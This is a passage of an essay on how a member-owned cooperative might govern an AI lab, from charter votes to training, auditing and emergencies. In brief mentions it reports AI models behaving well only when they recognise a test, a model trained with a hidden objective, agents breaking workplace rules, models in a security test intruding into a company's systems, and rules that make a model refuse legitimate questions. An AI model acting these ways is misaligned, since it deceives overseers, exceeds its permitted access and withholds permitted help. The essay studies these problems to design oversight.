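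A cooperative would have less influence over the companies that train the models. A developer that publishes its weights for free may earn nothing when a cooperative runs them on a third company's computers, and so lose nothing when the cooperative stops. Members could threaten to leave GreenPT over its electricity, but the Chinese developer of the model they run there might never notice. They would have more influence over a developer that sold access directly, although it would probably have much bigger customers too.

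Publicly funded developers may be more responsive. The Apertus team has to justify its grants, and having many regular users would help. It has already shown that it wants feedback from outside its laboratories. If a cooperative offered to test new versions with thousands of members in return for a vote on the charter, the researchers might be tempted to agree, despite their reluctance to share authority.

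Being able to switch models helps a cooperative only while there are good alternatives. Singapore's national AI program trained the first versions of its SEA-LION models from scratch, but more recent ones mostly adapt models from Google and Alibaba. Sanders and Schneier see this as a trade-off between cost and usefulness. If a government found it hard to keep up on its own, a cooperative of individuals would find it even harder. The program also plans to base a coming version on Apertus, a publicly developed model, so it has kept some ability to switch. But if the leading companies stopped publishing weights, cooperatives would have to rely on publicly developed models, and Ibrahim reports that weaknesses on key tasks still limit how well Apertus competes.

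Some people hope to depend less on commercial hosts by connecting computers that members already own. Graze has built co/core, an experimental system intended to combine idle machines into a large cooperative network. In June 2026 only one exchange was running, and its makers warned people not to use it for anything confidential. Even if it works, it will mainly help people run models, since training a large model requires thousands of processors with very fast connections.

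A large enough cooperative could eventually pay for training. About 200,000 members paying $15 a month would bring in $36 million a year, enough to cover the lowest estimate of Apertus's computing cost if none of it went to running the service. A million members could afford a model of that size and still pay for inference. But the first version of Apertus performed roughly like the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022, and a year of dues from a million members would cover less than four days of Anthropic's spending in early 2026 on computing for research and future models.

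Institutions could reach that scale sooner than individuals. Schneider has also proposed an inference cooperative for American universities and is still discussing it with them. A hundred universities contributing $2 million each would raise $200 million a year, and they already employ people who know how to train and test models. They could begin by buying inference together, then pay a public developer such as the Apertus team for changes they wanted, under a contract that gave them a vote on the model's charter.

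## From a member vote to a model's behavior: how authority would be exercised and checked

If a group of universities paid for a vote on a model's charter, they would still need somebody to train the model to follow each decision and somebody else to check the result. Nobody has published a complete design for this at a frontier lab. Several proposals cover parts of it, and a music cooperative called Subvert has worked out who decides what in a much simpler business. There is little else to copy, so the division of powers, the worked example and the emergency rules suggested here are sketches that no lab has tried.

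### Councils, trusts and vetoes

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* offers frontier labs several ways to share power without becoming cooperatives. One is a stakeholder council, a rotating group of experts and members of the public to which a company would send its most divisive questions. The council could make binding or advisory decisions, and it could hold a seat on the company's board or work under a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board does.

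Neither arrangement would give a council much power by itself. Other directors can outvote one representative, and a company can work around a contract. Stanger (2026) points out in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* that in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote Meta's speech rules without consulting or warning the Oversight Board. In Stanger's view, a company that creates its own overseer also decides what the overseer may review. A council at a member-governed lab would be harder to bypass if its powers came from a charter that managers could not amend.

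*Shared Code* also proposes evaluation juries of experts, who would score how serious a worrying test result was. This would help with results that are neither clearly acceptable nor clearly dangerous, though someone would have to choose the experts.

The Collective Intelligence Project suggests protecting a company's purpose with a perpetual purpose trust, which owns the company and serves a stated mission instead of particular people. The clothing company Patagonia has one. The project admits that investors are wary of this structure, that it usually needs positive cash flow before it can take on debt or outside equity, and that it is hard to introduce late. It is also hard to combine with member government, because trustees bound to a mission might have to overrule the members. As a compromise, the trust could protect a few clauses of the charter and leave everything else to a member vote.

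A golden share is a simpler arrangement, in which an outside organization holds one share that lets it stop specified violations of the company's mission. Investors keep their profits and most of their control, so this is probably the easiest of these ideas to add to an existing lab. An association of users could hold such a share and use it to block, say, the removal of a rule from the model specification. But the association could not use its veto to make the lab do something, such as run a safety test or raise the budget for one, and it would have to learn of a violation in time to stop it.

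*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) starts from the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for studying how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that the communities that last tend to follow eight principles. They have clear boundaries, and their limits on what members may take fit local conditions and what members contribute. Users can help change the rules, monitors answer to the users, and penalties start small. Members have inexpensive ways to settle disputes, the government respects the community's right to organize, and large systems are made up of smaller ones in nested layers.

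Garrido-Merchán rates how well existing institutions apply each principle to five layers of AI: data, computing, models, evaluation and energy. He describes ten recurring types of institution, such as the data cooperative and the public computing pool. The ratings are his own judgments, which he calls a map and not a measurement. Among the principles, graduated penalties rate lowest, and among the layers, energy does. He also concludes that a community controlling only one layer is fragile, because whoever controls another layer can undo its work. Members who wrote a lab's specification but had no influence over its computing supplier would be in this position.

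In communities like those Ostrom studied, fishermen can often see who is taking too many fish, but hardly any of a lab's members could tell whether it had trained its model as they asked. Of Ostrom's principles, monitoring is therefore the one a lab would need most and find hardest to copy.

### Who would decide what

Subvert runs a website where musicians sell their work. Its four classes of members are artists, record labels, supporters and workers. According to Subvert's *Governance & decision making*, workers make operational decisions, an elected board makes strategic ones, and all members vote on fundamental ones, such as a merger. Artists elect three of the nine directors, and the other classes elect two each.

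Subvert's *Decision Making Matrix* lists more than forty kinds of decision and records who decides each one, who must have a chance to comment, who is only informed and who can only propose. Managers can spend up to $50,000 on equipment, but a larger purchase needs the board's approval. The board approves changes to the cooperative's AI policy after consulting members, and a separate panel decides which content to remove. Members have the final say on selling half or more of the business.

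A lab could benefit from copying the distinction between a right to comment and a right to decide, since companies often blur the two. It would need to draft the rules carefully. One clause of Subvert's bylaws lets a simple majority of directors dismiss an officer, including the chief executive, while another requires two-thirds. On a nine-member board, the first clause requires five votes and the second requires six. A music site might resolve this conflict amicably, but at a frontier lab it could determine who controlled the company.

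A lab could divide its decisions as shown below, with more people deciding matters that are hard to reverse or depend on values, and fewer deciding those that are urgent or technical.

| Decision | Who decides | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the charter, selling the lab, publishing a frontier model's weights | All members, by a large majority | A regulator can forbid it |
| Choosing and removing directors | Members, voting by class | An outside officer runs the count |
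| Contested rules in the model specification | An assembly of members chosen by lot | A petition can force a full ballot |
| Starting work on a much more capable model | The board, with the assembly's consent | Regulators see the risk assessment |
| Budget, chief executive, computing contracts | The board | Members can replace directors |
| Releasing a model | The board, once expert staff certify the tests | The assembly's auditors can delay it |
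| System prompts, routine training, security fixes | Expert staff | Auditors can read a log of changes |
| Minimum safety standards | Outside regulators | Courts; members may set stricter standards |

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) would open even more of the process to collective decisions. The decisions they cover start with whether anyone should build a system for a given purpose, then extend to data, labels, model architecture and training objectives. They think different groups may deserve more influence at different stages, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much. At a lab, for example, the assembly might give writers extra seats for a decision about training data but not for one about cyberattacks. Bachmann and colleagues accept that advocacy groups or regulators may have to represent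 the public on subjects as technical as architecture.

Giving an assembly the final say would be unusual. *Artificial Utopia* (2025) notes that most existing assemblies only advise. In Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent citizens' council has chosen subjects for assemblies since 2019. The regional parliament must respond to the assemblies' recommendations, but the parliament decides. *The Right to AI* (2025) goes further, describing a system in which assemblies oversee the release and audit of AI systems while cooperatives own the training data.

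Members could not vote out an assembly whose decisions they disliked, and the assembly would depend heavily on whoever briefed it. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry asked 447 people to discuss online investment scams that used deepfakes. Stanger reports that support for making platforms disclose how their algorithms work fell by 27.5 points once participants had weighed the trade-offs. The participants may have learned something important or been given a slanted briefing, and outsiders would struggle to tell which. An assembly at a lab should therefore hear from witnesses chosen by both sides, as well as from the lab's staff.

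### From petition to ballot

Imagine a lab with ten million members, some of whom worry that its model is influencing elections. They propose a rule that forbids the model from trying to change how people vote and from writing political messages tailored to an individual.

Getting this onto a ballot could be hard. At Subvert, a proposal for the annual meeting needs signatures from 5% of eligible members and the agreement of one-third of the directors. The cooperative estimates that 1.5% of its members is around 300 people, which implies about 20,000 members and a threshold of about 1,000 signatures. The meeting, by contrast, is valid with only 100 people present. Directors who back a proposal can edit the petitioners' 250-word statement, and those who oppose it can add their own statements.

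In a lab with ten million members, a rule that 5% must sign a petition would require 500,000 signatures, which only a well-funded campaign could collect. The lab could instead require 50,000 signatures from verified members and let an independent election officer reject a proposal only if it was unlawful or impossible to understand. If the officer or the directors changed a proposal's meaning, the petitioners would notice at once.

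The assembly would then spend several weekends on the proposal. It might hear that volunteers use the model to draft leaflets and that local officials use it to remind people to register to vote, and it could sensibly narrow the rule in response. But staff might also exaggerate how difficult the rule would be to train. Few assembly members could contradict them, though outside researchers could if the lab let them see its evidence. A public transcript would help the petitioners understand why their proposal had changed.

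Members' intent can be lost when a ballot summarizes the rule they are voting on. "Protect elections from AI manipulation" and "Stop the model from helping political campaigns" could describe the same rule, but would probably get different results. The assembly should write the question and print the rule's full text beside it, so that anyone can compare them. Subvert keeps electronic votes open for at least 36 hours. Two weeks would be safer for a worldwide membership, though turnout would probably still be low.

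### From ballot to training

Once the members have passed the rule, staff must decide what it means in thousands of situations. Someone might ask the model which party would lower her taxes. A candidate might ask for a letter tailored to the residents of one street but not to any individual. The members may also have forgotten to say whether the rule covers elections to the cooperative's own board.

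Such gaps are common. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a model to choose between two reasonable values. On more than 70,000 of them, most of the twelve models tested diverged substantially. They also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's specification. All five fell short on about 5% of the requests that divided them most, compared with 1% of requests picked at random. Some of these failures came from contradictory principles.

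A lab could adapt this method to check a draft rule before training begins. If several models read the draft and then handle the same political requests very differently, the wording is probably unclear.

A clearly worded rule can still be wrong. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a clause in OpenAI's specification about preventing imminent harm. The clause called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so AI graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have saved the person's life. The assembly could guard against both problems by approving fifty sample conversations along with the rule, so that petitioners could check the staff's draft against them.

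The specification affects the model's behavior only once staff train the model on it. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a proposal from the research institute GovAI, Chan warns that a developer could respond to the public by changing its specification but not the model's behavior. This could happen even if the developer acts in good faith. If staff add a few hundred examples about persuasion to millions that reward helpfulness, the model may barely learn the rule. It may also apply the rule too broadly and refuse to explain what a political party stands for.

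Hardly anyone outside the training team would see this happening. Chan suggests that developers make one employee responsible for adherence to the specification and let staff blow the whistle on serious violations. A member-governed lab could also log the training data it adds for each resolution and let auditors inspect the log.

Putting the rule in the system prompt would be much quicker, but an engineer could remove it just as quickly. In July 2025 a change to the system prompt of xAI's Grok led it to make frequent antisemitic comments. Chan notes that the risk framework xAI published the following month described no measures to prevent unauthorized changes.

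### From testing to correction

The lab's own tests would come first. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that OpenAI uses to test 225 parts of its specification, or fewer than three per part on average. On these prompts, compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Most of the prompts are simple, everyday requests, so they would reveal little about how a model behaves when a campaign consultant is determined to get around a rule.

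Guo and Wolfe found that the AI grader scoring the answers was more accurate when each prompt came with a short note on what counted as compliance. Whoever writes these notes has considerable power over what a rule means in practice. A lab's staff could follow the members' text exactly and still define nearly every doubtful case as compliant, so the assembly should approve the notes too.

Outsiders can write their own tests without the lab's permission. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote a code of conduct for chatbots with input from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners, and tested 26 models against it. The code covers flattery and failing to disclose that the user is talking to an AI, among other things. The best model, Grok 4.7, violated the code in 13.8% of the checks. Violation rates were higher in longer conversations, which matters for persuasion because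 a model could shift someone's opinion gradually. The researchers published their opening questions but held back the longer conversations to see whether progress extended beyond the public test. A lab's members could pay for a secret test of this kind.

By the time the model is ready for release, the lab may have spent billions of dollars on it, and a competitor may have just launched a better one, so the board might accept a poor result on persuasion and promise to fix it later. Members would be more likely to notice if the charter required the board to publish every such exception, with the names of the directors who voted for it.

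Users may also get a different system from the one the testers saw. Chan discusses a partial remedy called hardware-signed attestation, in which a chip's cryptographic signature lets outsiders confirm which system prompt is running. According to Stanger, Apple already uses similar verification in its Private Cloud Compute service. Attestation could prove that the lab was running the approved files, but not that those files made the model behave well.

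A few months later, auditors hired by the assembly would test the model again and review users' complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that operators cannot fully understand how a system behaves without hearing from the people who have used it. A thousand complaints from one district just before an election might reveal a problem that a worldwide test had missed. However, people rarely complain about persuasion they haven't noticed, and a political party could organize false complaints.

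Chan points out that the rate at which a model follows a rule may mean little, because some behaviors are harder to instill than others. Managers would still like to tell members that the rate is 98%, and pressure to report good figures could lead a developer to write vaguer rules. Members would learn more from the ten worst failures, printed in full beside the results of the previous audit. The auditors should send their report straight to members, who could then compare it with the managers' version.

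If there are too many violations, the lab has to retrain the model or restrict political requests until it can. Managers might put this off, and if the board could only respond by dismissing the chief executive, it probably wouldn't do so over one badly trained rule. Ostrom's graduated penalties would help, because the board could begin with a public reprimand, then withhold bonuses, and finally block the next release. The auditors would have to check that the correction had worked and that the model hadn't started refusing legitimate questions.

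Even if nothing went wrong, the process might take eight or nine months: two for signatures, two for the assembly, one for notice and voting, and three or four for drafting, training and testing. Members who began in March would probably not have the rule working before a November election.

### What an audit can measure

Suppose the auditors give the model 2,000 political requests, chosen at random from the kinds that users make, and find 40 violations. The observed rate p is 2%. With n requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

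1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/2,000) ≈ 0.006

This is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.6%.

If the next audit finds 30 violations, managers might announce a 25% improvement. But the rate would have fallen by only 0.5 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.8 points on the difference between the two audits. A fall to 20 violations would be much more convincing.

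If 100 of the requests were in Swahili and produced 30 of the 40 violations, the model would be breaking the rule in 30% of Swahili requests and about 0.5% of the others. The overall rate of 2% would hide this difference.

A larger test would reduce the margin of error but would not correct the grader's mistakes. If the true violation rate is 2%, and an AI grader misses a fifth of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers, it would report about 52 violations in 2,000 answers, of which 20 would be false alarms. Zhang and colleagues found that any two of their three AI graders agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they read the same principles differently. People should therefore check a sample of the grader's decisions, including answers that it passed.

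Even if the audit found no violations in 2,000 answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. If users had ten million political conversations a day, that rate would mean 15,000 violations daily. A behavior that occurred once in 100,000 conversations would happen about 100 times a day, but the audit would have only a 2% chance of catching it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures that a small test would miss. They estimated how likely each question was to produce a harmful answer, rather than checking a single answer to it, and used the riskiest questions in a small set to forecast the worst risk in a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk for 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases involving misuse. That could tell a lab whether to worry, but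 a lab that expected 100 violations a day could still see 1,000. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble what users will ask.

Auditors could try to provoke rare behavior to study it. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared ways of doing this with a small model, after collecting a billion of its answers to learn what its rare behavior looked like. None of the methods was both efficient and accurate. Prompting the model to misbehave took few resources but gave a distorted picture. Training it on genuine examples eventually worked better, but someone first had to find those examples among a huge number of ordinary answers.

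A model might also behave well only when it recognizes a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions checks. Chan expects this problem to grow as models become more aware of their situation. In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Member auditors who had access only to the public chatbot would probably fail too.

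Testing a model with questions and answers also does not show how it behaves when it acts on someone's behalf. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), AI agents doing workplace tasks committed a violation in 40% of 2,304 runs, and even the four best models did so in 22 to 24% of theirs. Xun and colleagues cite a more alarming case, in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To audit the persuasion rule properly, auditors would have to give the model a mailing list and a campaign to run.

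### Secrets and emergencies

A lab cannot tell ten million members how to defeat its safeguards, or exactly which test showed that its model could help someone make a pathogen. It must also keep its users' conversations private and its weights secure. Managers could use these good reasons for secrecy to hide an embarrassing failure.

One check would be a panel of about a dozen member auditors with access to everything. The auditors would be chosen by lot from qualified volunteers and would have to pass background checks. They would publish their conclusions and a general description of what they had left out. Other members would have to trust those conclusions without seeing all the evidence, even though the auditors would spend much of their time with staff and might hope for jobs at the lab. They often could not explain a disagreement without revealing confidential information. Banning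 the lab from hiring them afterward would help, but it would also deter some of the best candidates.

Governments might keep secrets even from this panel. Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, frontier labs can voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of early access to certain models. The process for selecting those models is classified. Stanger reports that the government has shown the detailed framework to a few companies and will not publish it. An auditor from another country might never get permission to see the results.

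A regulator can inspect some things on members' behalf. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send their model specifications to the AI Office. According to Chan, they may also have to document whether their models follow the parts of those specifications that relate to major risks, such as harmful manipulation. The persuasion rule might fall under that requirement, but a rule about tone or flattery probably wouldn't.

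A member vote would be too slow in an emergency. Subvert must give members at least ten days' notice of a meeting, but a lab that learned its model was helping criminals shut down hospitals would need to act within hours. The lab's head of safety could have the power to restrict a model immediately. The restriction might lapse after three days unless the board renewed it, and after thirty days unless the assembly did. Managers should not be able to use the same power to release a model early or postpone an election.

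Temporary powers often last longer than intended, however. American presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979. Assembly members would probably renew a restriction too if they heard that people might die otherwise. An automatic end date can also be dangerous if it arrives while the directors are still arguing and the flaw remains. Restrictions can themselves do harm. For example, blocking political questions two days before an election might help whichever party is ahead.

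### Majorities that harm others

The persuasion rule could hurt a minority. A large party can pay people to write tailored messages, while a tenants' group or a small party may depend on the model for them. Supporters of the large parties could vote for the rule in good faith and never notice this effect. A hostile majority could do worse, for example by forbidding the model to help an unpopular religious group organize.

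The usual protection is to require more than an ordinary vote to remove certain rights. LSE's *Governance and Federation workstream*, a plan for member-owned and member-run online platforms, requires a large majority to change a platform's constitution. A lab's charter could require three-quarters of the votes, and a majority in every class of member, to remove a right to equal service or private conversation. Members who thought a new rule violated the charter could appeal to an independent panel that could suspend the rule.

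These rights would protect only the people the founders had thought of, and they would be hard to change even if the founders had made a mistake. The panel would also have to decide what "equal service" meant. The tenants' group might argue that the persuasion rule denied it equal service, while the lab might reply that the rule was the same for everyone. Because so much would depend on these judgments, those competing for control could turn to influencing who was appointed to the panel.

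Majorities might also vote to drop an expensive safety test. The charter could let a simple majority add a safeguard but require three-quarters to remove one. This rule would work less well if members disagreed about what counted as a safeguard. For example, refusing every question about drug doses would seem safer to some members but would endanger others.

Regulators can set a minimum standard that no vote can lower, much as central banks supervise Swift regardless of what its members prefer. But regulators may know less than the lab, usually move more slowly than the technology, and may answer to politicians. A government that could block a model's release would have the leverage to ask that the model treat the ruling party more kindly, and the persuasion rule would do little to prevent this if the request stayed secret.

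### Staff who hold the weights

A few engineers could copy the weights, run a model without its safeguards or quietly leave a resolution out of the next training run, whatever the charter required. The lab could require two people from different departments, and a custodian chosen by the assembly, to approve any transfer of the weights. AI agents with administrative passwords, like the one at the Inference Cooperative, would need similar limits.

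The engineers would still build and maintain the system that enforced this, so they would know its weak points. They could also leave together, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. The custodian would then be guarding a model that nobody knew how to maintain. Good documentation and a support contract with another lab might keep the service running for a while but would not produce the next model.

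If the internal checks failed, members could still leave. Stanger thinks people should be able to move their accumulated conversations and corrections to another AI provider, as they can move a phone number to another carrier, and that their other protections are not really rights without this ability. LSE's plan would also let a dissatisfied group copy the platform's open-source software and start again under its own rules. At a frontier lab, such a group would also need a copy of the weights and enough money to run them.

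Members usually lose something by leaving. Subvert's members can resign at any time, but they give up any claim on its assets, and supporters do not get their $100 membership fee back. If the board changes the member agreement, members who object have 30 days to withdraw before the new terms bind them.

Departures could also make the remaining members easier to ignore. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that the first people to leave a declining organization are often those who care most about quality and would have complained the most if they had stayed.
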